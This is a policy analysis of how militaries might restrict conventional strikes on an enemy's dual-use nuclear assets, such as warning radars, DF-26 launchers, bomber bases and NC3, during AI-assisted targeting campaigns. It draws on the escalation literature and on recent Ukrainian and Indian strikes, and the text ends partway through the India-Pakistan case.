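# Restricting strikes on nuclear-related targets in AI-accelerated conventional campaigns

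## Why a conventional campaign can threaten nuclear forces

A conventional campaign is a war that the attacker wages from the air or with missiles, without using nuclear weapons. When the defender has nuclear weapons, some targets that the attacker wants to destroy for ordinary military reasons also support the defender's arsenal. A nuclear-related asset is any weapon, base, sensor or communication system that a state uses for its nuclear forces, even if it also has conventional uses. Striking enough of these assets can persuade the defender that the attacker intends to disarm it, whether or not it does. Militaries can limit such strikes with lists of objects that crews may not strike, or may strike only under certain conditions, and with rules that reserve certain approvals for senior leaders.

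A nuclear force needs nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) as well as missiles and bombers. NC3 comprises the warning sensors, command posts and communications links through which a state detects an attack and orders the use of nuclear weapons. Many writers add intelligence and call it nuclear C3I. A state that loses its NC3 may have no way to order a launch, even if all its missiles survive.

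### A radar, a launcher and a base

A Russian early-warning radar detects incoming missiles, but it also tracks objects in space, which can help Russia locate American satellites to attack in a conventional war. *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018) points out that a US planner therefore has a good conventional reason to destroy the radar, which is to protect those satellites. Russia's leaders, however, would see a gap in their ability to detect a nuclear attack.

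An asset is dual-use if it supports both nuclear and conventional operations. American warning satellites and radars are dual-use because they watch for nuclear attack and also cue defenses against conventional ballistic missiles. A radar can also become dual-use without being modified. Acton (2019) noted in *For Better or For Worse* that only one American missile-warning radar, at Fylingdales in the United Kingdom, was then likely to matter much for defense against conventional missiles. If other states build longer-range conventional missiles, more of these radars will help detect them, and those states will have a reason to blind radars they could previously ignore.

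Some missile launchers pose a different problem because they can fire both nuclear and conventional weapons. China's intermediate-range DF-26 reportedly comes in a single version that can carry either warhead, and Russia's Iskander system fires short-range missiles with either. Other Chinese missiles come in separate nuclear and conventional variants that look much alike. An attacker trying to hit only conventional weapons could tell those variants apart with good enough intelligence. With the DF-26, the attacker would need to know which warhead the missile was carrying that day, and destroying a conventionally armed launcher would still leave China with one fewer for nuclear use. According to Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*, China and Russia are both deploying more of these ambiguous ground-launched missiles.

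Even if nothing on a base is dual-use, a strike on its conventional forces can wreck its nuclear forces as collateral damage. Russia keeps nuclear-capable strategic bombers on the same airfields as other aircraft. Some Russian and American ports host submarines both with and without nuclear weapons. Some Chinese missile bases run both nuclear and conventional brigades, and Acton and colleagues infer that the brigades' command systems may also be located together.

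Nuclear forces or NC3 are "entangled" when they share assets with conventional forces or when conventional weapons can attack them. Acton (2018), in *Inadvertent Escalation and the Entanglement of Nuclear Command-and Control Capabilities*, counts a command system as entangled if it is merely vulnerable to non-nuclear attack, so a transmitter with a purely nuclear purpose becomes entangled once someone fields a conventional missile that can reach it. He thinks entanglement is increasing, partly because precision, cyber and anti-satellite weapons keep improving. The United States also relies more on dual-use systems than it once did, and budget cuts have left it with fewer spares. The conventional war plans of the United States, Russia and China all appear to put growing weight on attacking the other side's command systems.

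### Escalation by choice, by surprise and by mistake

*Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, a 2025 paper from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), distinguishes three kinds of nuclear escalation. Escalation is deliberate when a state intends it. It is inadvertent when a state did not anticipate that its action would escalate the conflict, probably because the action crossed a rival's threshold. It is accidental when it results from a mistaken or unauthorized act.

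Accidental and inadvertent escalation require different safeguards. If a crew destroys a nuclear-armed missile because an analyst took it for a conventional one, any resulting escalation is accidental, and better identification would have prevented it. If a crew destroys a Russian radar to protect satellites, any escalation that follows is inadvertent. More accuracy would not help in that case, because the targeting information was correct and the crew hit what it intended to hit. Someone has to know why the radar matters to Moscow and have the authority to stop the strike, which is why Acton wants to make a senior Pentagon official responsible for addressing the problem.

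It is hard to know a rival's threshold for nuclear use, because thresholds differ and states reveal only part of them. China pledges not to use nuclear weapons first. Russia and the United States reserve the option of first use against a broad range of threats, including non-nuclear ones. In its 2024 doctrine, Russia put more emphasis on air attack as a condition for nuclear use and named drones alongside aircraft and missiles.

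### From an incidental attack to nuclear use

James Acton, who co-directs the nuclear policy program at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls the radar case an "incidental attack." In such an attack, one belligerent strikes the other's dual-use command, communication or warning systems to undermine its conventional operations, and also degrades its ability to conduct nuclear ones. Acton describes three ways such an attack could lead to nuclear use.

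The first risk is crisis instability, the pressure on a state that fears for its nuclear forces to act before it loses them. Suppose the United States cuts Chinese communication links to win a conventional battle. Beijing can see the damage but not the reason for it. It already worries about an American first strike, even a purely conventional one, and about American missile defenses that might intercept any Chinese missiles that survived. Attacks on command links would look like the start of such a strike. Other operations can raise the same fear. A hunt for Chinese attack submarines may look no different from a hunt for the submarines that carry nuclear missiles, and a cyber intrusion meant only to collect intelligence may look like a weapon.

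A state that fears for its nuclear forces usually responds with steps short of nuclear use. It may disperse its mobile missiles, put bombers on alert or issue threats. Washington could then interpret those steps as preparation for a nuclear strike, even if Beijing or Moscow took them to protect its weapons. Acton and colleagues describe a more dangerous sequence for Russia. If the United States attacked Russian warning satellites, Moscow might begin the procedure for launching its intercontinental missiles, so that it could fire them at very short notice if its ground radars then went dark or detected an attack. The danger is greatest for a state that plans to launch while enemy warheads are still in flight, since such a plan depends entirely on warning. In 2019 Acton thought China was considering moving toward such a plan.

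The other two routes begin with strikes on the United States. Misinterpreted warning is the mistaken belief that a nuclear attack is coming. In Acton's example, Russia fires conventional missiles at targets in Europe, American defenses shoot down too many of them, and Russia attacks the US early-warning system so that more of its missiles get through. The United States might conclude that Russia is preparing for limited nuclear strikes on the American homeland.

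US strategy aims to limit the damage the country would suffer in a nuclear war, probably by attacking the enemy's nuclear forces and intercepting any missiles that survive. That takes sensors good enough to find mobile missiles and cue the defenses. If China began to destroy those sensors during a conventional war, American leaders might fear that this damage-limitation window would close before the war turned nuclear, and feel pressed to act at once. Acton (2018) expects damage-limitation operations to fail, as he clarified in a preface later added to the abstract of *Escalation Through Entanglement*, after some readers took him to be claiming that the United States could disarm China or Russia. But the government openly plans for such operations, and leaders in a large war might not understand how badly they would work.

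Acton thinks crisis instability is the most likely route to escalation when the United States is the attacker. He also thinks the response is more likely to be nuclear threats than nuclear use.

These arguments rest on reasoning about incentives, and there are grounds for doubt. Almost all Chinese analysts place great trust in their country's no-first-use pledge, and neither China nor Russia generally regards inadvertent escalation as a serious risk. Acton and colleagues reply that this confidence makes such escalation more probable, because leaders who discount the risk take fewer precautions in peacetime and assume the worst about ambiguous events in wartime. That is plausible, though it is hard to say what evidence could count against it. Large arsenals are also very difficult to destroy. SIPRI's researchers expect the retaliatory forces of technologically advanced nuclear states to remain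 survivable in the near term, and see more exposure in smaller arsenals such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea. This weakens the case for a disarming strike more than it weakens the case for worry, since crisis instability depends on what the defender fears. Acton thinks the same risks very likely exist in wars that involve neither Russia nor China, but he has not researched how severe they are.

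### How a target gets from a file to a strike

Whether a planner ever stops to ask what the radar means to Moscow depends on the procedure that puts it on a list. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) divides the American procedure, the joint targeting cycle, into six phases, which can overlap:

1. The joint force commander, who leads all the services in the campaign, sets objectives and priorities and decides which targeting approvals to delegate.
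2. Analysts study how the enemy's systems work and develop files on particular targets, and staffs place those that pass review on target lists.
3. Specialists match weapons to targets and estimate the effects, including harm to civilians.
4. The commander approves, amends or rejects the draft list of priority targets, and planners assign forces to it.
5. Units plan their missions, check that the targets are still valid and carry out the strikes.
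6. Staffs assess what the strikes achieved and feed the answer into the next round.

Target nomination, the proposal to add a particular object to the list of things to attack, comes before the commander's decision in phase 4. Regional US commands maintain a target database for their war plans, so analysts can do much of the work before a war begins. Planners should identify an escalation risk in phase 3, where the Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for an estimate of second-order and higher-order effects as well as physical damage. However, the Joint Chiefs' examples of higher-order effects are diplomatic fallout from collateral damage and the economic cost of repairs after the war. Neither would give planners much reason to object to striking a warning radar in an unpopulated area.

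Phase 5 contains a shorter sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. A sensor detects a possible target, operators identify, locate and track it, a commander decides whether and how to attack, a unit attacks, and someone checks the result. People often call this sequence the kill chain, according to the student guide of the Joint Targeting School (2017), which trains American targeting staff.

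The chain has more time when planners learn of a target early. Deliberate targeting covers targets that planners know about early enough to schedule an attack or hold one ready, and the school's guide says planners usually focus on the period 24 to 72 hours ahead. Dynamic targeting covers targets that appear or change too late for that, normally within the current 24 hours. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* warns against equating deliberate targeting with fixed targets and dynamic targeting with mobile ones, since planners can schedule attacks on most mobile targets. The same general intelligence standards apply to both kinds of targeting, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff concede that staffs might describe a dynamic target in less detail before the attack.

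The Joint Chiefs use the mobile ballistic missile as their example of a target that planners know exists but cannot locate in advance, and so must attack dynamically. As a result, the targets whose warheads are hardest to identify tend to go through the fastest process. The Joint Targeting School suggests that commanders set up "quick fire" links from sensor to shooter, with defined conditions for bypassing the normal channels of command and coordination. Bypassing those channels makes sense against a missile about to hit friendly troops, but it also removes people who might have asked whether the missile was nuclear.

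AI decision support adds speed and volume to this procedure. The SIPRI researchers sort such software by function: descriptive systems organize data, predictive systems anticipate events, and prescriptive systems recommend actions. Software that proposes targets, such as the US military's Maven Smart System, is at least partly prescriptive. The researchers worry most that a human will stay in the process but lose the conditions for exercising judgment, because there is less time, the reasoning behind a recommendation is opaque, and users tend to accept the software's output without much scrutiny (automation bias). They also expect AI to be good at predicting physical events, such as where a missile will land, but bad at predicting intentions. Planners would need to predict intentions to judge how Beijing will interpret the loss of a radar. Better detection of mobile launchers may also give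 the defender more reason to fear for its arsenal. Most of this is inferred from the known weaknesses of such systems, not measured by studying targeting staffs at work, but it is clear enough that these effects increase the risk of nuclear escalation.

To hold back a strike on a nuclear-related radar, launcher or base, someone has to recognize its nuclear role and intervene before the weapon is launched. Which safeguards still make that possible when there are more proposed targets and less time for each?

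## Which nuclear-related assets to spare, and what sparing them costs

Knowing that a radar has a nuclear role is not enough to decide whether to strike it. Before anyone can write a list, political leaders and commanders have to decide which nuclear-related assets to protect from their own forces, and how much conventional military advantage they will give up to do so. They need to know how much the loss of an asset would weaken the enemy's conventional forces, and how much it would look to the enemy's leaders like the start of an attempt to disarm them. The decision is easy when only one of these effects is large, but for many nuclear-related assets both are.

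### What the attacker wants and what the defender sees

Sparing missile-warning radars and satellites would probably give up the least military advantage. Acton judged in 2019 that Chinese and Russian warning radars generally could not detect the conventional weapons the United States then had, so the conventional reason to attack them was that they could track American satellites. The case for attacking warning systems may get stronger with boost-glide weapons, which ride a rocket and then glide to the target at hypersonic speed. These weapons are largely invisible to the radars, but early-warning satellites can detect their launch. Acton expected that once the United States fielded conventional versions, it would have a new reason to attack Russian warning satellites, which had perhaps played no part in conventional war before.

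Attacking warning systems has also become more dangerous. In *Optimal Deterrence*, a Council on Foreign Relations report, Acton cites Pentagon assessments that China now keeps part of its nuclear force on alert with warheads mated to missiles, and is well on the way to being able to launch before incoming warheads detonate. That ability would make China more dependent on its warning sensors.

Command posts attract attackers because losing a few can paralyze a whole force, and strikes on them alarm defenders for the same reason. Early in the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, American stealth aircraft bombed the air force headquarters, the air defense operations center and the presidential palace. In a study published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Shawn Rostker describes what similar strikes might do in North Korea, which, unlike Iraq in 1991, has nuclear weapons. Kim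 Jong Un keeps tight personal control of the arsenal in peacetime, but in a crisis he would probably authorize launches in advance so that his units could fire even if an attack killed him. South Korean plans nevertheless include an option to eliminate the North's leadership in extreme circumstances. Rostker warns that trying this could set off the launch that Seoul wants to prevent.

This could happen even if the attacker does not kill Kim. If conventional strikes cut his communications, commanders in the field might conclude that he was dead and carry out their orders. Yet communication links are among conventional planners' most wanted targets, because missiles and ships are far less dangerous when they cannot receive targeting data. At his 2024 confirmation hearing to lead US forces in the Indo-Pacific, Admiral Samuel Paparo called attacks on the enemy's command, communication and surveillance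 systems "the number one priority."

A missile launcher that may be nuclear can also be firing conventional missiles at the attacker's ships and bases. The Pentagon says China's DF-26 can hit land targets and ships as far away as the Indian Ocean from the mainland, and is designed for quick changes of warhead. An American commander within its range would want to destroy it, but doing so would also shrink China's nuclear force. Searching for missiles can cause alarm even without a strike. Acton asks planners to consider keeping surveillance aircraft away from the areas where Chinese and Russian intercontinental missiles patrol, since those missiles survive by staying hidden.

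Navies hunt attack submarines to protect their own ships. But China and Russia keep their nuclear-armed missile submarines in "bastions," home waters that other forces defend, and an attacker who enters a bastion to sink the defenders also puts the missile submarines at risk. A rule that only banned trailing missile submarines would sacrifice little military advantage, because those boats contribute little to a conventional war. Banning entry to the bastions would sacrifice more, because enemy attack submarines could shelter there.

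Bombers are most vulnerable on the ground. An attacker has a good conventional reason to destroy them there, since a bomber that launches conventional cruise missiles one night can return with more the next. But if much of its bomber fleet is destroyed in one night, the defender cannot know whether the attacker meant to stop the cruise missile strikes or weaken the nuclear deterrent.

Of these assets, air defenses are the least closely tied to nuclear weapons, and attackers usually strike them early. In 1991, US Army helicopters first destroyed two Iraqi early-warning radars, opening a ten-kilometer-wide corridor for jets on their way to bomb Scud missile sites. If a nuclear-armed state saw an attacker destroy its radars and then its missiles, it would have good reason to think that a disarming strike had begun. An air force could hardly spare every air-defense battery and still fly over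 the country, but it could spare those that mainly protect nuclear bases if it knew which they were.

### How ordinary operations wear down a deterrent

Barry Posen, an American political scientist, argued in a 1982 article that NATO could threaten the Soviet Union's nuclear forces without deciding to. His example was the alliance's northern flank, where Soviet missile submarines operated in the same region as the conventional fleet NATO would have fought. Intense operations against that fleet might have endangered the submarines and therefore Moscow's ability to retaliate. According to Kuhn, a researcher whose proposals build on this work, Posen also drew on statements by US Navy spokesmen suggesting that Soviet missile submarines would have been high-priority targets even in a conventional war.

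Posen's 1991 book, *Inadvertent Escalation*, extended the reasoning to the air war in central Europe. To reach their conventional targets, NATO pilots would have had to suppress Soviet air defenses, which would also have weakened Soviet defenses against nuclear-armed aircraft. Commanders would thus have reduced the enemy's deterrent by doing their normal jobs competently. The argument explains why the pressure to escalate would build, but we cannot infer from it how Moscow would have responded.

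Caitlin Talmadge applied a similar argument to China in *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2017). She concluded that an American conventional campaign "almost certainly would erode significant components" of China's nuclear capabilities, even if Washington did not intend this. Her argument also depends on how Chinese leaders would interpret the damage. In a large war, they might assume the worst about American intentions and, despite their no-first-use pledge, see limited nuclear use as the least bad way to stop the losses.

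Dennis Blair, a retired admiral who once led US Pacific Command, replied that American planners know the danger and take extraordinary precautions against attacking any state's nuclear arsenal. But his reply mostly doesn't address Talmadge's concern, which is the damage to nuclear forces from strikes aimed at other targets. Outsiders also cannot check his assurance, because the war plans are secret. Matthew Kroenig and Mark Massa question more broadly whether mixing nuclear and conventional systems makes inadvertent escalation likely.

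In *Balancing Lethality and Restraint* (CSIS, December 2025), Frank Kuhn of the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt turns this literature into proposals for targeting staffs. He assumes that the United States will not use nuclear weapons first in a conventional war, and that target selection is the main thing it controls. He then looks for thresholds that, if crossed, might provoke an enemy to use nuclear weapons, and groups them by where the attacker strikes, what it strikes and how fast.

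The clearest geographic threshold is the enemy's homeland, especially the area around the capital. Kuhn cites a CSIS wargame and a 2024 RAND report that both treat strikes on mainland China as a serious step. American officials seem to share this view. In a National Security Council wargame under President Obama, senior officials answered a limited Russian nuclear strike by using nuclear weapons against Belarus, because they thought hitting Russia itself was too escalatory.

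The targets Kuhn lists are nuclear forces, assets that serve both nuclear and conventional missions, and infrastructure whose loss would kill many civilians. He is also concerned about tempo. American commanders prefer to strike hard and all at once, and in the 1991 Gulf War the coalition hit about 1,200 targets in the first 24 hours. An attack on that scale against a nuclear-armed state could make its leaders desperate, even if no individual target were objectionable. A single operation can also cross several thresholds at once, and Kuhn thinks each one adds to the risk.

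Kuhn wants the Pentagon to study whether nuclear forces, their support systems and sites near the capital should formally count as "sensitive," a category that sends proposed strikes to the secretary of defense or the president. He also suggests studying whether commanders could limit attacks on the enemy's homeland and dual-use assets to nonlethal or non-kinetic means, such as cyber operations. He does not propose new rules, and he admits that restrictions conflict with military effectiveness.

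The non-kinetic option suits some assets better than others. If the attacker jams a launcher's targeting data, the launcher and its crew survive and the defender can use them again, though the same jamming might block a nuclear order. A warning satellite's nuclear value lies entirely in what it can see, so blinding it deprives Moscow of as much warning of incoming missiles as destroying it would.

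### Five strategies for a war with China

*Project Atom 2025* (Williams, MacKenzie and Tiedens, 2025), a study of escalation with China, collects five strategies from experts who disagree about whether showing restraint makes escalation less likely. Only one of the strategies comes close to a rule about sparing nuclear forces.

Adam Mount, an independent scholar, suggests that a US president could declare that conventional strikes on an enemy's nuclear forces must meet the same standard as American nuclear use. The United States would then consider such strikes only in extreme circumstances, to defend its vital interests or those of its allies. Mount limits the pledge to cases in which American forces can tell China's conventional systems from its nuclear ones, so it is unclear whether it would cover the DF-26 missile. His narrower alternative is a promise not to attack China's strategic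 nuclear systems preemptively, with nuclear or conventional weapons, as long as the American homeland is not at risk. Neither version would rule out strikes on the Chinese mainland. Mount hopes that Chinese leaders could compare American operations with the prewar statement and judge American intentions more accurately.

Mike Albertson, of the Center for Global Security Research, is closer to the opposite view. He wants a larger arsenal of cheap, precise conventional missiles that can reach deep into China, so that Beijing stops regarding its interior as a sanctuary for critical strategic capabilities. He presents this as a way to deter war and may not favor firing at nuclear bases once one began, but a Chinese planner who read the proposal would be unlikely to conclude that those bases were safe.

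Matthew Costlow, of the National Institute for Public Policy, objects to predictable restraint in general. He argues that if Chinese leaders think Washington is preoccupied with avoiding inadvertent escalation, Washington should consider escalating in ways they do not expect, so that Beijing loses confidence that it can control the pace of a war. He does not call for strikes on particular nuclear assets, but a published list of protected targets would undercut his strategy because Beijing would know what to expect.

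Kori Schake, of the American Enterprise Institute, warns that the only sure way to prevent escalation is to give up the aims of the war. She would consider widening the conflict geographically, such as by striking China's artificial islands or its base in Djibouti, which would hurt Chinese forces without touching the mainland. In the editors' summary, Rebecca Shrimpton of the Asia Group counts conventional long-range precision strike, nuclear forces and missile defenses among the capabilities that matter most for deterrence. She also wants Washington to keep trying to open crisis communications with Beijing, but her position leaves open which particular targets to strike.

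Williams and colleagues doubt the deterrent value of transparency and think the United States may need to keep its doctrine ambiguous. This is a stronger objection to Mount's public pledge than to restraint itself, since a commander can spare a warning radar without telling anyone. Secret restraint prevents the physical damage that Posen and Talmadge describe, but it does much less to prevent the misreading, because Beijing has no promise to check American behavior against.

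In *Optimal Deterrence*, Acton urges the United States to stop targeting enemies' nuclear forces, command systems and leaders with nuclear weapons, and to declare that it has stopped. He would aim nuclear weapons only at conventional forces and the industry that supports a war. For conventional operations, he asks only that planners weigh the pros and cons of staying away from missile patrol areas, limiting submarine hunts in the bastions and not attacking command systems that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. He says that each restraint would make the conventional war harder to fight, and that nobody can judge the trade-off properly without classified information.

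### What restraint costs

Launchers that the attacker spares can keep firing. Suppose a defender has 40 dual-use launchers, each of which fires one conventional missile every two days. If the attacker spares them for ten days, they fire 200 missiles, and if defenses stop three-quarters of those, 50 get through to ships, runways and fuel depots. These numbers are invented, and a real defender might run out of missiles first, but they show why a commander would resist the rule. The attacker would not have destroyed all 40 launchers on the first day anyway, so some of those missiles would have gotten through without the rule. The number of additional missiles that get through because of the rule could be modest if the launchers are mobile and hard to find.

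A military that spares command systems mostly loses time. Acton's example is the Baltic states, where NATO had few forces in 2019 and planned to rely on rapid reinforcement. He expected that in a war the United States would probably strike deep inside Russia, including at command and communication sites, to slow the Russian advance. Without those strikes, Russia might take more ground before reinforcements arrived. NATO could reduce its need to attack these sites by stationing more troops in the region beforehand, but Moscow would find that provocative. NATO would also have to pay for those troops every year in peacetime, while a targeting restriction would have no downside until a war started.

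A slower campaign also uses more weapons. Williams and colleagues report that the United States would probably run out of some long-range precision munitions in less than a week of a Taiwan conflict, based on CSIS wargames, and that industry needs about two years to build crucial advanced missiles. They also cite a 2024 Center for a New American Security report that concluded a protracted war could make limited nuclear use attractive to China. This possibility is the most awkward objection to restraint because it concerns nuclear risk. If sparing China's command links turns a short war into a long one, the restriction may remove one reason for nuclear use while creating another.

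The strength of that objection depends on whether striking the links would shorten the war. Planners who promise that striking command systems will bring a quick victory have an interest in believing it, and China could have backup links unknown to outsiders. The objection is strongest for assets that directly support an invasion fleet and weak for a missile-warning satellite.

Restraint can also change how the defender arranges its forces. If an opponent learns that launchers near nuclear weapons are safe, it has a reason to put conventional launchers there. It also has a reason to shelter attack submarines in a bastion or move a conventional headquarters into a nuclear command bunker. Mount reports that US officials already think China mixes nuclear and conventional systems on purpose to raise the risk of nuclear escalation. He does not say whether they are right, and there are more ordinary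 explanations, such as the savings from sharing roads, guards and communications. An American restriction would strengthen the incentive to mix them, whatever China's original motive was.

Sheltering is risky for the defender, though, because parking conventional launchers among nuclear missiles gives the attacker a reason to search the area and, if restraint breaks down, to bomb it. China cares about the survival of its nuclear force, so it may not want to attract attention to it. The attacker can also reduce the incentive to shelter forces this way by protecting specific objects rather than whole areas. A rule that covers nuclear missiles and warhead storage, but still allows a strike on a conventional headquarters two kilometers away, gives the defender fewer places to shelter conventional forces. But it requires much better intelligence and a weapon that will not damage the wrong building.

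### Total, early and conditional bans

A total ban forbids attacks on a class of asset for the whole war. It is the easiest restriction to teach to crews and explain to an enemy, and it requires no new judgments during battle. But it also gives the enemy the most reliable shelter. It makes most sense for assets with high nuclear value and low conventional value, such as missile submarines and, at least for now, most of the radars that watch for intercontinental missiles. If a total ban covered the DF-26, American sailors would have to accept fire from launchers that their own side had promised never to hit, and it is hard to imagine a president keeping that promise after the loss of an aircraft carrier.

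A ban that applies only at the start of a war keeps strikes on nuclear-related assets out of the huge first wave, when the defender knows least about what is happening, and gives diplomats a few days to explain the war's limits. But the restriction also hampers the attacker most in those opening days. Williams and colleagues note that the United States would have to join the fighting within days to stop an invasion of Taiwan, and Kuhn expects American forces to target command and surveillance systems early.

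If such a ban expires on a fixed date, the defender may see a sudden wave of attacks on radars and launchers that the attacker had left alone all week. To Beijing, that could look more like a decision to disarm China than the same strikes would have on the first day. Lifting the ban one class of target at a time, each by a separate decision, would reduce the shock, but it would also give commanders repeated chances to argue for the next step.

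A conditional ban lasts until the enemy does something specified in advance. Mount's narrower pledge is conditional because it holds only while the American homeland is not at risk. That condition could fail quite early. In a 2022 wargame that Williams and colleagues describe, China struck American bases in Guam, and the fighting eventually reached Hawaii, Alaska and California. If any attack on American soil ended the restriction, one conventional missile might open every Chinese nuclear base to attack at once. A better condition would name the kind of attack and allow strikes only on the assets that took part in it.

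The narrowest exception for launchers removes protection from an individual launcher once it has fired. This does the most to discourage sheltering, because the enemy can keep a launcher safe only by not using it. The attacker can also explain the strike afterward. Kuhn suggests that if the United States hits dual-use assets to stop attacks on its forces, it could tell the enemy that it is not trying to destroy the enemy's ability to retaliate. Dispersing a launcher should not end its protection, since the enemy may only be trying to keep it safe.

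Even this rule has a gap, because a launch shows only what the launcher was carrying when it fired, and a DF-26 crew can load a different warhead for the next shot. The rule is also much harder to apply than a total ban, which needs little more than a correct entry in the target database. Under the conditional rule, someone has to establish during a dynamic strike, while the launcher is moving, that it is the one that fired and that the exception still applies.

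## Conventional strikes on nuclear-related assets and what followed

Ukraine and India have each attacked a nuclear-armed neighbor at or near assets that support its nuclear forces. Ukraine hit Russian bomber bases in December 2022 and June 2025 and Russian early-warning radars in May 2024, and India hit Pakistani air bases in May 2025. These strikes are better evidence about escalation than theory or wargames, because real leaders had to decide how to respond. Neither Russia nor Pakistan responded with nuclear weapons. But each attack damaged little or none of the defender's nuclear forces, so it is unclear how much this should reassure a planner preparing for a much larger war.

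### Russian bomber bases, December 2022

On December 5, 2022, drones hit two air bases deep inside Russia: Engels-2, in the Saratov region, and Dyagilevo, near Ryazan. Engels is about 600 kilometers east of the territory Ukraine then controlled and is home to Tu-95 and Tu-160 bombers, which can carry nuclear weapons. Jennings (2022), in the defense publication Janes, listed one Tu-22M bomber as damaged at Dyagilevo and two Tu-95s as reportedly damaged at Engels. Russia's defense ministry said the attacks killed three soldiers and injured four.

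The bombers also had a conventional role. Russia was using aircraft from both bases to fire cruise missiles at Ukraine, according to The Kyiv Independent's *US neither enabling nor encouraging Ukraine to strike targets in Russia*. The Institute for the Study of War judged in its *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 5* that Ukraine probably wanted to disrupt those attacks and show that it could reach Russia's strategic assets.

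Ukraine neither confirmed nor denied responsibility, so outsiders do not know who approved the strikes. US Secretary of State Antony Blinken said that Washington had "neither encouraged nor enabled" attacks inside Russia, but The Jordan Times noted that he did not criticize them. The United States was withholding long-range ATACMS missiles at the time because it feared a direct clash between Russia and NATO. Withholding the missiles did not prevent the strikes, because Ukraine apparently used old Soviet reconnaissance drones it had modified itself.

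President Vladimir Putin convened his security council. Russian military bloggers were angry largely at their own commanders for failing to protect the bases. Russia kept bombing Ukraine with conventional missiles.

This was a fairly weak test of the fear that a defender will mistake a conventional attack for the start of a disarming strike. Russia's leaders could easily see why Ukraine wanted to hit aircraft that were bombing its power stations. They also still had almost all their bombers, as well as the land-based missiles and submarines that carry most of their long-range nuclear weapons.

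### Two early-warning radars, May 2024

The strikes on two Russian nuclear early-warning radar sites were a better test because their purpose was much less clear. On May 22, 2024, Ukrainian drones attacked the site at Armavir, in southern Russia, and satellite images later confirmed damage to at least one of its two radars. On May 26, a drone flew more than 1,100 miles to reach the other site, near Orsk, close to Kazakhstan. *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars* (Liang, 2024) reports that images of Orsk showed signs of fire around the facility but no damage to the radar itself.

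A Ukrainian official told the Washington Post that the country's Military Intelligence Directorate, the GUR, carried out the attacks to reduce Russia's ability to track Ukrainian drones and missiles in the south. An American official disagreed and said the sites had not supported Russia's war at all, according to the Post's article, which also ran in the Anchorage Daily News as *US concerned about Ukraine strikes on Russian nuclear radar stations* (2024). Outsiders do not know whether President Volodymyr Zelensky personally approved these targets.

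Acton (2024), in *The United States Should Not Further Loosen Its Prohibition*, takes a position between them. He thinks the Armavir radar could probably detect some ATACMS missiles, which the United States had by then supplied. But the radar faced south, away from most of Ukraine, and covered only a small part of the war zone, including Crimea and Kherson. Ukraine's ATACMS were also getting through the defenses there while the radar was still working. So hitting Armavir had a real but modest military benefit. Acton finds no direct military benefit in attacking Orsk, which covers the Middle East and western China. When the Post asked why Ukraine would target a site so far away, the Ukrainian official replied only that Russia had switched all its capabilities to the war.

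The United States did object this time, but only after the drones had struck the radars. The year before, when the GUR was planning attacks on Moscow for the first anniversary of the invasion, Washington asked Kyiv a few days beforehand to call them off. Ukraine complied, according to a leaked US intelligence report that two senior Ukrainian military officials later confirmed. An ally can stop a strike if it learns of the plan in time and the attacker values its support. Washington's formal restriction covered only weapons it had supplied, so it did not apply to the radar strikes, which Ukraine carried out with its own drones. Soon after those strikes, the Biden administration relaxed the restriction, letting Ukraine use American weapons against Russian units attacking from across the border.

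Some Russian politicians blamed Washington. Dmitry Rogozin, a senator and former deputy prime minister, speculated that the United States had known about the operations or even directed them. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov accused Washington of irresponsibly failing to prevent them and warned of an "asymmetrical response." These statements may be propaganda, but Acton thinks such accusations probably reflect real suspicion in Moscow. If so, Russia's leaders had to consider whether Washington was weakening their warning system to prepare for a nuclear war, the misreading that writers on entanglement worry about.

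Russia's doctrine at the time allowed nuclear use in response to a non-nuclear attack on its nuclear command and control. Ukraine's radar strikes were arguably such an attack, but Russia did not use nuclear weapons. Acton had not expected it to. He wrote that the threat in the doctrine should be taken "seriously rather than literally," since nuclear use would have been out of proportion to the damage. He thought Russia was more likely to make nuclear threats or raise the alert level of its forces to deter Ukraine from hitting more radars. The radar strikes may have contributed to Russia's decision to name drones in its revised doctrine later that year, but we cannot isolate their effect from that of the many other attacks on Russian territory.

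Russia's warning system has some redundancy, so Acton doubts that the strikes reduced its performance much. The greater danger was that Ukraine might continue them. After Armavir, Russia had little reason to believe its other radars were safe, and it would presumably have felt more pressure to respond after losing a fourth or fifth one.

### Ukraine's attack on the bomber fleet, June 2025

On June 1, 2025, Ukraine's Security Service (SBU) launched small drones from trucks parked near several Russian air bases, including Belaya in Siberia and Olenya in the Arctic. Zelensky said that the operation used 117 drones and took more than 18 months to prepare. He publicly took credit for it, so there is little doubt that Ukraine's top leadership approved it. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that about 20 were hit, of which about 10 were destroyed.

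This attack did far more damage to Russia's nuclear-capable bombers than the 2022 attacks, and Russia no longer builds the Tu-95 or the Tu-22M. But the motive was again conventional, because Russia was still using such bombers to launch cruise missiles at Ukrainian cities.

The White House said Ukraine had not told it about the operation beforehand. Keith Kellogg, President Trump's envoy for Ukraine, warned that attacking part of an opponent's nuclear triad raises the risk because nobody knows how the opponent will respond. Putin told Trump he would have to respond, and a few days later Russia fired a large wave of conventional missiles and drones at Ukraine. Russia had already launched many attacks of that size, so it is hard to say how much of this one was retaliation.

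Human pilots controlled the drones remotely. The SBU said that some drones lost their signal and then used artificial intelligence to continue along a planned route to the target. In that account, the software helped drones reach aircraft that people had already selected, so we can learn little from the operation about what happens when AI speeds up target selection. Planners had a year and a half to consider how Moscow would react, and they went ahead with the strike.

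### Nur Khan and Kirana Hills, May 2025

India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025 after a terrorist attack in Indian-administered Kashmir. Before the fighting began, Indian media cited government sources as saying that Prime Minister Narendra Modi had let the armed forces choose the targets and timing of the response. If so, commanders may have selected some sensitive targets without a separate political decision on each.

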